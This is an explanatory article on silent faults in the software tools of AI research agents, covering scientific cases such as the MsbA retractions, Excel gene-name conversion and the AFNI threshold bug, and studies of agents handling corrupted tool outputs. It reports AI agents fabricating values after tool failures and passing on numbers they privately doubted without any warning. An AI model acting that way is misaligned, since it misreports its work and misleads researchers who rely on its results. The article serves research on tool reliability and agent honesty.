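# How AI research agents can detect silent faults in their own software tools

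## What is a silent fault, and why does a successful run not rule it out?

A silent fault is a defect in software or hardware that produces wrong results without an error message. The program finishes, and its output has the right format and a believable size, so nothing marks it as wrong. Scientists have dealt with such defects for as long as they have used computers. AI systems now face them too, because they run their own experiments and analyses using simulators, databases and code libraries that other people wrote, or code that they wrote themselves a few minutes earlier.

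A *research agent* is an AI system that plans and runs experiments or analyses by calling software tools and acting on what they return. Most are built around a large language model, the kind of model that runs chatbots. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent only if it, and not a human, selects the next action in at least one stage of the research. The *toolchain* is everything between a question and a reported number: hardware, operating system, compiler, libraries, data services, analysis code and wrappers. A *wrapper* is the code that lets an agent call a tool and passes the tool's output back, sometimes shortened or altered.

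*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines *fault* and *failure*, two terms from dependability engineering. In simplified form, a fault is a defect in some part of the toolchain, and a failure is a wrong or incomplete output that the fault causes. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, so a tool that has worked a thousand times may still be faulty.

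A failure is loud if the system signals it and silent if the system does not. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives an example of each. A data service fails loudly if it times out and reports the timeout. It fails silently if it returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records with no sign that 9,000 are missing. The agent then describes what it received as "the records". (Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, and call the kind of failure described here "unsignaled".) The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, a warning about a correct result or tool.

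### One number, followed back through its layers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave AI agents office-like tasks with files, databases and a small web server, and made some of the tools malfunction. In one run, the agent reported a total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, but the correct total was $48,750. A tool had returned only half of the rows, which the agent had added correctly.

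Kaynar and colleagues knew where the fault was because they had introduced it. Someone who saw the figure of 32,000 in a finished report would have to search the whole toolchain for the cause, because any layer could have changed the total without raising an error.

The search might begin at the data source, which may hold only some of the sales or cap the number of records it returns. The wrapper is next. It may cut a long response to fit what the model can read at once, or drop a column, such as the one that marks refunds. Gaps in these two layers account for most of the failures that Singh and colleagues confirmed in an audit of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents.

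The analysis code, which the agent has often written itself, can also have silent faults. Suppose it matches each sale to a customer before adding up the sales. The usual way of joining two tables drops every row that has no match, without warning. The libraries that the code calls can also hide problems. By default, pandas, a Python library that many scientists use for tables, leaves missing entries out of a sum. This is documented and often what the user wants, but if a third of the prices failed to load, the total would still look normal. It would also look normal if the library's arithmetic had a defect.

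The compiler, the layer below the libraries, translates source code into instructions for the machine. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the machine adds from left to right, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two numbers first. Some compiler settings allow this reordering to make programs run faster. Nobody would notice the difference in a revenue total, but in a simulation that feeds each step into the next millions of times, it can grow until it changes the result. A defect in the compiler itself can be worse, because it can turn correct source code into wrong instructions.

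A silent fault can start in the chip itself. In *silent data corruption*, a program ends normally, with no sign of an error, but its outputs differ from those of an error-free run. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report on the processors in Google's data centres and estimate that manufacturing defects make about 1,000 chips in every million capable of this. The industry expects no more than 100 to 500 chips per million to leave the factory with undetected defects of any sort, including those that crash the machine. Processors already known to be defective gave wrong outputs at a median rate of 820,000 per billion hours of testing, or roughly one every seven weeks for each chip under continuous test. A defective chip doesn't fail on every run, because its voltage, temperature and internal state vary, so the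 same machine may give the right answer on a second attempt.

Failures spread through these layers in the chain that Avižienis and colleagues describe, where the failure of one component reaches the next as a fault. The truncated read was a failure of the file tool, and the analysis code received it as bad input. A defect anywhere in the stack has become a number by the time it reaches the agent.

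### Faulty tools, misused tools and invented values

A wrong figure in an agent's report may come from a faulty tool, from the agent misusing a working tool, or from the agent making the figure up. These causes call for different remedies, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

The revenue total came from a faulty tool, but silent faults can also come from misusing a sound one. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent, on tasks that use CAMB, a standard program for computing the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background (the faint radiation left over from the early universe). By default, CAMB multiplies each point of the spectrum by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, a factor that cosmologists usually include, where ℓ is a whole number that stands for angular scale. At ℓ = 1000, the factor is about 160,000. A caller who wants the plain spectrum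 has to set `raw_cl=True`. On one task, the agent left this setting out in most of the ten trials, and the curves were wrong by a factor of around 100,000, with no error raised.

The agent was running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may well do better. But Rawat and Flek also point out that the documentation available to the agent did not specify a unit convention for this quantity. The interface therefore made the mistake easy to make. Singh and colleagues found a similar mistake with ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on how proteins bind to DNA. Its score is −10 times the logarithm of a significance value, so a score of 50 means a value of 0.00001. The agent treated the score as a general measure of confidence.

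Invention is the remaining cause. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) isolated it by making Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that could never return a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's response could not support, or gave a false reason for withholding one. Under a typical operator's instructions, the rate of dishonest answers was 0.0 percent when the response carried an error status, and 45.3 percent when the status was "ok" but the word REDACTED replaced the value. This links invention to silent faults, since the model almost never made things up when the tool reported an error. In *PRBench* (2026), which has agents reproduce physics papers, agents that got incorrect output without an error message typically accepted it as valid, and in the worst cases resorted to fabrication.

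The label given to an error can mislead readers about its cause. Kaynar and colleagues class the 32,000-dollar answer as a "fabrication" because the agent asserted a wrong figure as fact, although the agent invented nothing and the tool caused the error. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark by Harsh Soni, uses finer categories: skipping a tool that the task needs, ignoring its result, fabricating its output, and calling a tool without need. All four describe the agent's conduct, so none would cover an agent that faithfully passed on a faulty tool's output.

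Checking tools and their outputs is a remedy for faulty tools. It also helps when a tool's interface makes it easy to misuse, because an output that is off by a factor of 100,000 is wrong whether the tool or the agent caused the error. An agent that invents values even though its tools work correctly is a different problem, which has to be solved in the agent.

### The oracle problem

The obvious way to catch a wrong result is to compare it with the right one. Software testers call a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues give this definition in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* and trace the term to William Howden in 1978. An oracle is easy to build for a program that sorts names, but often none is available for research software, because people run it to find out something they don't know. Without a practical way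 to tell whether its output is right, a program is untestable in the ordinary sense. Weyuker (1982) gave an early account of this difficulty in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*.

Barr and colleagues compare each practical oracle with an ideal one that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. Checking that a program finished without crashing is what they call an implicit oracle. This check is nearly complete, since correct runs seldom crash, but it is not sound, because it catches only obvious faults and by definition accepts every silent failure.

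*Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a systematic review, found that 30 percent of the studies it covered reported the oracle problem as a challenge. In place of an oracle, researchers usually compared results with a second program, a simplified case that can be solved by hand, or experimental measurements, or they used professional judgement. They have probably relied on judgement more than the literature records. A physicist who has spent a month on one calculation, for example, has a sense of what the answer should look like.

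Agents run many more analyses than people can inspect, and Singh and colleagues call the resulting backlog of unexamined results "verification debt". The material needed for a later inspection is often missing too. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues assessed, 83 percent released their code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

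An agent also tends to use each result immediately as the input to its next step. If every step has the same independent chance *p* of failing silently, a chain of *n* steps has no silent failures with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1 percent chance and 100 steps, that is about 37 percent. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, and real faults are not independent, since one defective library can corrupt every step that calls it. Claims can also become stronger as they pass from one step to the next. A partial list of records is a minor limitation in a database, but it becomes a false statement once an agent treats it as complete and draws a conclusion from what is missing. Singh and colleagues call this "silent amplification".

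When an agent has no known correct answer to check a result against, it can compare the result with something else that should agree with it. The easiest comparison is a *cross-platform rerun*, which repeats the same code on the same data with different hardware, operating systems, compilers or library versions. In *differential testing*, the agent gives the same input to two or more existing programs that should agree, and investigates any difference. Often one of them is a *reference implementation*, an established program whose output people treat as the standard. If no second program exists, someone can write one from the specification without copying the original code, which is called *independent reimplementation*. Correct programs may differ in their last digits, so all these comparisons need a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. Separately written programs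 can also fail on the same input, which is called *common-mode failure*. If they fail in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the fault.

Other checks don't need a second program. A *metamorphic relation* is a known rule for how the output must change when the input changes in a particular way. For instance, shuffling the rows of a sales table must not change the total, and a tool that reads only the first half of the table would usually break that rule. An *invariant* is a property that every correct output must have. For example, the number of rows included in the total must equal the number of rows in the table. *Provenance* is the record of the data, code, versions and steps behind a result, which an agent can use to compare what happened with what was supposed to happen.

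All of these can miss things, and it is hard to say how often when the right answer is unknown. An experimenter can measure this by inserting a fault on purpose, called a *planted fault*, as Kaynar and colleagues did with the truncated read. Because the experimenter knows the right answer, they can count how often an agent or a check detects a wrong one.

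## Which silent faults have been documented in scientific software?

When a fault has not been planted, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a wrong result can go unnoticed for years. Scientists have traced such results to a reversed sign, gene names converted to dates, a statistical threshold set too low, repeated random numbers, and searches that stopped at the first thousand records.

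### A reversed sign in protein crystallography

In December 2006, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute began retracting five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial proteins that move substances across the cell membrane. The first notice was *Retraction* by Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006).

X-ray crystallographers send X-rays through a crystal of a protein and measure the strength of thousands of scattered beams, which they call reflections. To compute an image of the molecule they also need the phase of each reflection, which the detector cannot record. Chang's group recovered the phases with the help of heavy atoms, such as mercury, that it had soaked into the crystals. Heavy atoms make the two reflections of certain pairs differ slightly in strength. This *anomalous difference* is

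Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|,

where |F| is the amplitude of a reflection and the whole numbers h, k and l identify it. The group used a program of its own to convert measured intensities into amplitudes. The program swapped the two members of each pair, so every Δ kept its size but changed its sign.

*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) explains why the output looked right. The search for the heavy atoms always yields two mirror-image arrangements that fit the data equally well. With correct data, only one arrangement leads to a readable map of the protein, and the crystallographer keeps that map. With the sign reversed, the wrong arrangement gives the readable map, which is a mirror image of the correct one. Jeffrey checked this by deliberately reversing the sign in data from two other proteins. The statistics that crystallographers watch at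 this stage hardly changed, because reversing the sign does not change the size of the differences.

The mistake would have been hard to miss in a high-resolution map. At 1.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the mirror-image map fits only D-amino acids, the mirror images of the amino acids that make up natural proteins. But the first MsbA study had a resolution of 4.5 ångströms, at which it is very difficult to see even which way a helix winds. The group built an ordinary protein model into the mirror-image map, and essentially every atom was in the wrong place.

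One statistic should have raised doubts. The *free R factor* measures how badly a model predicts reflections left out of the fitting, and for the first MsbA model it was near the bad end of the range for structures at that resolution. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once. The free R factor fell by 7 percentage points, but the gap between the errors on fitted and unfitted reflections widened from 7 points to 11, a sign of overfitting. The group also left weak reflections out of the fit, which made the agreement look even better. Jeffrey judges that the group paid more attention to reaching a publishable value than to how well the model fitted the map.

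Comparison with a known protein would not have shown which model of MsbA was correct. Part of MsbA resembles part of HisP, whose structure was already available. For the *Salmonella* version of MsbA, the wrong model matched HisP slightly better than the corrected model does, with 195 atoms lined up to within 1.3 ångströms on average, against 176 atoms to within 1.5. Jeffrey suggests this is because the resemblance was common knowledge before anyone built the models. A check is much less informative if the person who produced the result already knew what it would be checked against.

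The error persisted through five papers between 2001 and 2005, partly because each structure influenced how the group read the next map. Other specialists had doubts from the start. Christopher Higgins, who worked on the same family of transporters, told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that his side "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Electron microscopists had published a structure of EmrE in 2003, and the two X-ray structures that followed were completely different from it, as Korkhov and Tate (2009) recount in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*. The matter became pressing only in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published a much clearer structure of a relative of MsbA. Unlike Chang's structures, it agreed with the biochemical evidence.

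By then other scientists had cited the five papers 729 times. Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, writes that several researchers had been unable to publish results that contradicted the structures, and that at least one had lost a grant application because of such results. So belief in the wrong structures also kept some of the evidence against them out of print. Chang told Gawrylewski that about ten lines of code were responsible for the wrong structures.

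### Gene names that turn into dates

Spreadsheet programs automatically infer what kind of data a cell holds. If a biologist opens a list of human genes in Excel, the program converts SEPT9 to a date without warning and displays it as 9-Sep. The change is easy to overlook in a table with thousands of rows. *Reproducible Data Analysis With R in Laboratory Hematology* (2026) describes a related problem in hospital laboratories, where spreadsheets round long specimen numbers or convert them to scientific notation. Two specimens could then have the same number.

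Biologists have known since 2004 that Excel can damage gene names. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016) searched the supplementary files of papers in 18 journals and found damaged names in 704 of the 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, or 19.6 percent. That finding attracted much attention, so Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues expected an improvement when they scanned genomics papers from 2014 to 2020. *Gene name errors* (2021) reported damaged names in 3,436 of the 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists, or 30.9 percent. The yearly share stayed between 28 and 33 percent.

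Abeysooriya and colleagues covered many more journals, and their script also recognised a form of damage that the earlier search had missed, so their higher figure does not mean that the problem had grown. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so a date converted back to text or a plain number may turn into five digits. SEPT9 entered in 2016, for example, would become 42622. Such numbers accounted for about 16 percent of the damaged files in a subset that the team examined.

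These figures also don't show what share of papers reached wrong conclusions. Losing a few genes may make no difference to a study of thousands, and some scientists have argued that the errors matter little. Abeysooriya and colleagues regard them as a symptom of a broader problem, since a spreadsheet that silently changes a gene name could hide other errors too. The errors can also affect later analyses, because software that matches a published list against a gene database will find no entry for "9-Sep" and may drop the row.

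A gene name that has been converted to a date sometimes can't be recovered, because different genes can produce the same date. MARC1 and MARCH1, for example, both become 1 March. *Gene Updater*, a paper on a repair tool of the same name, reports a test on files published in June 2022. Of 81 files with gene names, 28 contained date errors, and the tool could repair about four fifths of those. It failed where the file held an ambiguous date and no other description of the gene.

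These errors are much easier to find than to prevent, because no gene has a name like "9-Sep" and a script can search for such entries without any information about the biology. After a script flagged 3,470 papers, Abeysooriya and colleagues checked every suspect file by hand and found that only 34 of the papers were false alarms.

The committee that names human genes has since renamed those most vulnerable to being converted to dates by Excel (SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1), and since 2023 Excel has let users turn off automatic conversions. But Abeysooriya and colleagues counted 1,544 vulnerable names across 104 groups of organisms, and old files still contain the errors. According to *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (2026), damaged names are still common in the Gene Expression Omnibus, a large public archive of genetic data. A research agent that works in Python will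 not convert the names itself, but it can easily download files that contain converted names.

### A faulty threshold in brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity. The analysis divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tests each one for a response. With so many tests, some voxels pass by chance, so researchers often count only clusters of neighbouring voxels that are larger than chance would be likely to produce. AFNI, a widely used software package, includes a program called 3dClustSim that calculates the minimum cluster size by simulating images of pure noise and recording how large the clusters in them become.

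In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson reported in *Cluster Failure* that 3dClustSim, a program in the AFNI brain-imaging software, had contained a fault for 15 years. In effect, the program searched too small an image. Large clusters have fewer chances to arise in a smaller image, so the program set the minimum size for a significant cluster too low, and findings looked more significant than they were. The program outputs only a number of voxels, and a minimum that is somewhat too low doesn't look wrong. AFNI's developers corrected the fault in 2015, while the paper was in preparation.

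The three researchers found the fault in a test with a known answer. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been performing a task at set times. Because there was no task, any response the software detected was a false positive. The software should have reported false positives in about 5 percent of analyses, but with some settings the rate reached 70 percent.

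The AFNI fault cannot explain all of this, because two other packages, SPM and FSL, also gave inflated rates. *Cluster failure revisited*, a follow-up by the same group, attributes the excess mainly to two properties of the scans. Distant voxels resemble one another more than the standard methods assume, and the smoothness of the images varies from place to place. The long-range resemblance appears even in scans of phantoms, the inert objects that technicians use to test scanners. In a commentary on *Cluster Failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) point out that some of these methods also depend heavily on one setting, the resolution to which the software resamples the images. Eklund and colleagues had left it at its default.

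So there were two problems, a programming error in one package and a mistaken assumption shared by several. Correcting the code fixed only the error. Comparing the packages with one another might also have exposed the error, but it would have been a poor way to find the shared assumption. 3dClustSim is still in use and now has an option that drops the old assumption about how voxels resemble their neighbours. A dementia study, *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* (2026), used that option on the advice of AFNI's developers.

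### Repeated random numbers and other faults in machine-learning libraries

Silent faults are easy to miss in machine learning because a model trained by faulty code usually still learns something. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues examined 1,168 resolved problem reports about Keras, a library for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one type, a trained network behaves differently after a user saves and reloads it. The count includes only bugs that somebody noticed and reported, so it does not indicate how many remain.

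A better-known case involves PyTorch and NumPy, two libraries that each work as designed. PyTorch, which many researchers use to train neural networks, can load data through several worker processes at once. On Linux, each worker normally starts as a copy of the main process. The copy includes the current state of the random number generator in NumPy, the standard library for numerical work in Python, so all the workers draw the same random numbers.

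If code uses NumPy to crop each training image at random, the aim is that the network never sees quite the same picture twice. But when four PyTorch workers load the data, all four apply the same sequence of crops to different images. PyTorch usually starts new workers from the same state at the next pass through the data, so the sequence repeats. Training runs normally, and accuracy may be a little lower than it would have been. Hardly anyone would suspect a fault, because nobody knows what accuracy to expect from a new model.

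PyTorch's documentation described this behaviour, but few users seem to have acted on it. In 2021, Tanel Pärnamaa, a machine-learning engineer, downloaded over 100,000 public code repositories and selected those that used NumPy's random numbers with several workers. More than 95 percent of the selected repositories had the fault, including code from OpenAI and NVIDIA and one of PyTorch's own tutorials. Later that year, version 1.9 of PyTorch began to give each worker a different starting point. How much the repetition changed published results is unknown.

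### Incomplete answers from scientific databases

The faults described so far arose in software that people ran themselves. An agent usually reaches a scientific database through at least two further layers: the wrapper and, beneath it, the database's API (application programming interface), which other programs use to send it queries. The most detailed study of the problem to date is Singh and colleagues' audit of these layers in ToolUniverse, published in September 2026.

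They count an interaction as a silent failure if the tool call appears successful, the result is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and neither the agent nor the user gets adequate notice of the limitation. This definition is broader than the one used for most scientific software, because it can include cases where every value the tool returns is correct.

The audit sorts failures by seven places of origin:

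| Place of origin | What goes wrong | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The database itself is limited or ambiguous | AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, lists a genome database as a habitat |
| API, function missing | The website offers a function that the API lacks | KEGG, a database of biological pathways, has mapping tools that only website users can reach |
| API, function incomplete | The API leaves out some fields or options | AMPSphere's website shows predicted antimicrobial activity, but its API does not return it |
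| Wrapper, function missing | The API offers something that no wrapper passes on | AMPSphere's overall statistics |
| Wrapper, function incomplete | The wrapper drops part of what the API returns | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, omits scores for the quality of each genome |
| Agent, use | The agent cannot use the output | None confirmed |
| Agent, interpretation | The agent misreads the output | The agent misapplied KEGG's rule for when a pathway module is complete |

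Singh and colleagues began with a sample of 63 databases and other resources. A coding agent read their documentation, release notes and user complaints, and listed places where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to disagree. The team turned these suspicions into requests and had a second agent, running on the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, carry them out through ToolUniverse. The requests did not mention a possible fault, because the team wanted to see what the agent would do in ordinary use. A language model judged each run first. Two team members then checked 198 test cases from 15 of the tools by hand, repeated the calls, and confirmed 91 failures.

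Of these, 52 arose in the API layer, 25 in the wrapper, and 11 in the databases themselves or the agent's interpretation. The team could not place the other three. Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 instances, followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. Only six instances involved data that were incorrect, mismatched or ambiguous. In this sample, the agent received less than it needed, with no sign of the gap, far more often than it received a false value. For example, the ClinicalTrials.gov website clearly shows when a trial has posted no results, but through ToolUniverse the agent got a success message and an empty field, which could equally mean that the results had failed to load.

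An agent can report a false total when a search tool shortens its list of results. The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000. Suppose a researcher asks how many entries concern a certain type of protein, and the true answer is 8,000. The search finishes normally and returns 1,000 genuine records in the correct format. The agent counts them and reports that the data bank holds 1,000 such entries.

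The researcher may well find a count of 1,000 suspiciously round. But if the researcher then asks for the typical resolution of those entries, the agent will compute a median from the records it has, and the median won't be a round number. It will describe only the 1,000 entries that the search returned first. If those are the oldest, the median will make the field look years behind its true state, and the researcher won't be able to tell from it that the search was limited.

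Singh and colleagues describe the limit as a feature of the API in one place and as a gap in the wrapper in another, so it is unclear which layer causes it. The effect on the agent is the same either way, but anyone repairing the fault has to know which layer it is in.

Each of the 198 test cases began as a suspected fault, and 91 of those suspicions (46 percent) proved right. The figure therefore does not measure how often scientific tools fail. The choice of tools is a further problem. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that they selected the 15 tools because documented candidate failures were available to investigate, but in another they call the selection random. They warn that the proportions do not represent typical tools.

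Some of the 91 also do not clearly fit the definition. If an API has no function for drawing a pathway map, an agent cannot successfully call one, so the failure is silent only if the agent improvises an answer and presents it as the database's own. The audit does show that well-known biological databases have such gaps and that an agent can encounter them through an ordinary request.

### Tools that agents write for themselves

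Some agents write their own tools and keep them for later tasks. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes such a system for X-ray astronomy. Zhou argues that checking a task's results is not enough to catch a defective tool, and cites a benchmark in which 215 of 222 agent-written tools were wrong on every test input the agent had not seen.

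The benchmark comes from *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026). They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sessions of 11 related tasks, such as decoding an unfamiliar binary file format or fitting a curve to data. When the model lacked a tool for a task, it could write a Python function and save it for the rest of the session. Afterwards, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran each saved function on 10 to 22 new inputs for its intended task.

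The model created tools under three procedures. Under two of them, all 138 tools failed on every new input. Under the third, which had the model decide whether a tool was needed before writing it, 7 of 84 tools got at least one new input right. The tests were possible to pass, since handwritten programs passed all of them for all 16 skills in the benchmark, and the model itself produced a fully correct record checker in three separate runs. Running the handwritten programs also exposed two faulty test entries, which no program could have passed because the expected answers were missing. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repaired them, and no agent-written tool's score changed.

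Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute to overfitting the fact that a tool can be useful for one task and wrong on everything else. The model writes a decoder that fits the example it was given, and the task's checker tests only the answer for that example. A human programmer can make the same mistake, for instance by assuming that a field is always eight bytes long because it was in the one file at hand. The fault has no effect until someone runs the function on a file with a longer field, and by then the function may have a reassuring name and a record of success.

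The best example comes from a separate trial with Claude Sonnet, a stronger model. In one session, the task score reached 95 percent even though the decoder central to the task failed all 12 new inputs. The fault was not entirely silent, because the decoder had passed only half of the tests the model wrote for it.

The main result also needs careful interpretation, because the 222 tools crashed about half the time on inputs designed to cause trouble, and a crash is not a silent fault. The sessions that produced the tools completed only 31 to 34 percent of the tasks that could be checked. In an earlier run of the same tasks, the model completed 34 percent without creating any tools. Most of the 215 defective tools therefore can't have passed their task checks and failed only on new inputs, and many probably contributed little to any success.

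The 97 percent failure rate also comes from one small model, tested on file formats that it could not have known from training. Current models are far better programmers and should fail less often. Even for them, one correct answer is weak evidence that the tool behind it is correct, and an agent that saves the tool will rely on it again.

### How the faults came to light

| Form of fault | Case | Means of discovery |
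|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | Chang's protein structures | Another group's structure of a related protein |
| Silent data conversion | Gene names in spreadsheets | A search for entries that cannot be gene names |
| Faulty statistics code | AFNI's 3dClustSim | Tests on data that contained no real effect |
| Faults inside a library | Keras | Reports from users |
| Repeated random numbers | PyTorch with NumPy | An engineer's own project, then a search of public code |
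| Incomplete output | ToolUniverse | Comparison of documentation, website, API and wrapper |
| Defective agent-written tool | Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's benchmark | New inputs with known answers |

In nearly all of these cases, somebody compared the output with information that the faulty software had not supplied. That information ranged from a new protein structure to the knowledge that no gene is called "9-Sep". In some other well-known cases, the comparison was with a second operating system (the Willoughby–Hoye scripts in chemistry), a second processor (chips that miscalculate), other companies' programs (seismic data processing) or a rival group's code (a long dispute over supercooled water).

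The table cannot include faults that nobody could check by comparison, and there is no way to tell how many of those exist. Comparison can also fail when the evidence is available, as it did with the EmrE structures. A conflicting structure was published in 2003, but the retraction came three years later. When two results disagree, at least one is wrong, but somebody still has to take the disagreement seriously and work out which.

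## How often do AI agents notice that a tool has returned a wrong result?

An agent can investigate a wrong result only if it suspects that something is wrong. Researchers measure how often agents notice wrong results by secretly changing what a tool returns and watching what the agent does next. In these experiments, agents react to most explicit error messages but miss a large share of the wrong values that arrive without one. They also pass along some values they doubted.

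### A broken calculator

In an early test, Sun, Min and colleagues (*Tools Fail*, 2024) gave language models 300 simple arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's answer that they had altered. They replaced a digit (changing 25 to 21, for example), changed the magnitude (25 to 205) or flipped the sign (25 to −25). The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5, all now obsolete.

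When the calculator gave a wrong answer, the models often copied it and invented a justification. Accuracy fell by up to 47 percent below the same model's best result without a calculator. Accuracy improved when the prompt warned that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output. GPT-3.5 rose from 46 to 81 percent, provided that it also reasoned step by step. GPT-4 started higher and rose from 86 to 89 percent.

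Sun and colleagues then mixed in 300 correct answers and asked the models only to accept or reject each answer. This was easier, and models often rejected wrong answers that they had been unable to correct. GPT-4 judged correctly 92 percent of the time without any warning. Command-R was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct answers too.

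Whether a model noticed an error depended more on how many characters had changed than on how large the error was. All five models also got much worse at noticing errors when the correct answer exceeded a million. This is a problem for scientific work, where a tool can return 9,200,000 instead of 1,200,000, a large error that changes only one character.

### Adoption and override

In the calculator test, the tool's answer was already in the prompt, whereas an agent decides when to call a tool and can call it again if the result looks odd. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models in this more realistic setting. The models came from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families, and most were small or mid-sized. Each had one of three tools: web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarised documents) or a code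 executor, which runs programs that the agent writes.

When a tool returns false content, the *adoption rate* measures how often the agent's final answer includes it. A high rate is not always the agent's fault, because people give agents tools to find out things the model does not know. The *override rate* therefore counts adoption only on questions the model can answer without the tool, defined here as answering correctly in at least two out of three attempts.

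For the code executor, the test consisted of 300 arithmetic problems. After each successful run, the experimenters' software replaced every number *o* in the program's output with

o′ = s × o × r  or  o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100.

Here *p* is a randomly drawn percentage and *s* is +1 or −1, so the answers to half of the problems also had their sign reversed. In the subtler condition, *p* was between 1 and 100, and was below 10 about half the time. With *p* = 10, a correct answer of 200 became 220, 181.8, −220 or −181.8.

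| Tool | Example of a plausible corruption | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A former German chancellor named as the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | A summary that says the Transformer, a well-known neural network design, uses convolution instead of attention | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 220 instead of 200 | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents still adopted 24.5 percent of the wrong numbers when the errors were larger, with *p* ranging from 101 to 10,000. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit, after reading altered search results.

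Models varied widely around these averages. In the subtler code condition, Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9 percent of the wrong numbers and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4 percent. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94 percent of the problems unaided, but gave up about half of those correct answers when the executor returned a different answer. Models spotted reversed signs more easily. When the sign stayed the same, they adopted roughly half of the wrong numbers even on problems they could solve, so 35.5 percent probably understates the risk from a fault that only shifts a value.

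Yang and colleagues also presented the same false outputs to six of the models as information from the user instead of a tool, and adoption fell from 40.2 to 1.8 percent. The two conditions differed in other ways, including access to the tool, so trust in the tool may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result shows that a model's caution with numbers in an ordinary prompt is a poor guide to its caution as an agent.

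Some agents doubted a wrong value but passed it on anyway. Two Qwen models provide their full reasoning, which shows how often this happened in code runs where they adopted a wrong number. One model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 percent of these runs and contained the correct value in 73 percent. For the other, the figures were 96 and 64 percent. Across search and code, only 4.2 percent of final answers that adopted wrong content included a warning, or 1.5 percent excluding Muse, which warned far more often than the others.

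Nearly every model also called the code executor more often when it was faulty. But the fault affected every run, so repeating the calculation could not produce the right answer. An agent could have exposed the fault by running code to print the number 1.

### Why the error message matters

In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, invented answers almost disappeared once the tool reported an error, which suggests that agents respond more to the error signal than to the content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether this also applies to noticing faults. The test used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, travel bookings and share trading. Most trials contained one fault. Three kinds of fault came with an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the call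 succeeded but the result was wrong. For example, a number was off by 20 to 60 percent or an item was missing from a list.

The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in an ordinary version and a reasoning version, which works through a problem at length before answering. A separate model read the tool's result and the agent's next statement, without being told whether there was a fault, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message, 58.8 percent of trials with a silent fault and 26.8 percent of trials with no fault.

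An agent that objects to 26.8 percent of correct results will also object to some wrong ones by chance, so the 58.8 percent complaint rate for silent faults overstates how often agents detect them. If chance complaints are just as common when there is a fault, then the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in about (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or 44 percent, of the trials in which the agent would otherwise have said nothing. The same calculation gives 88 percent for explicit errors.

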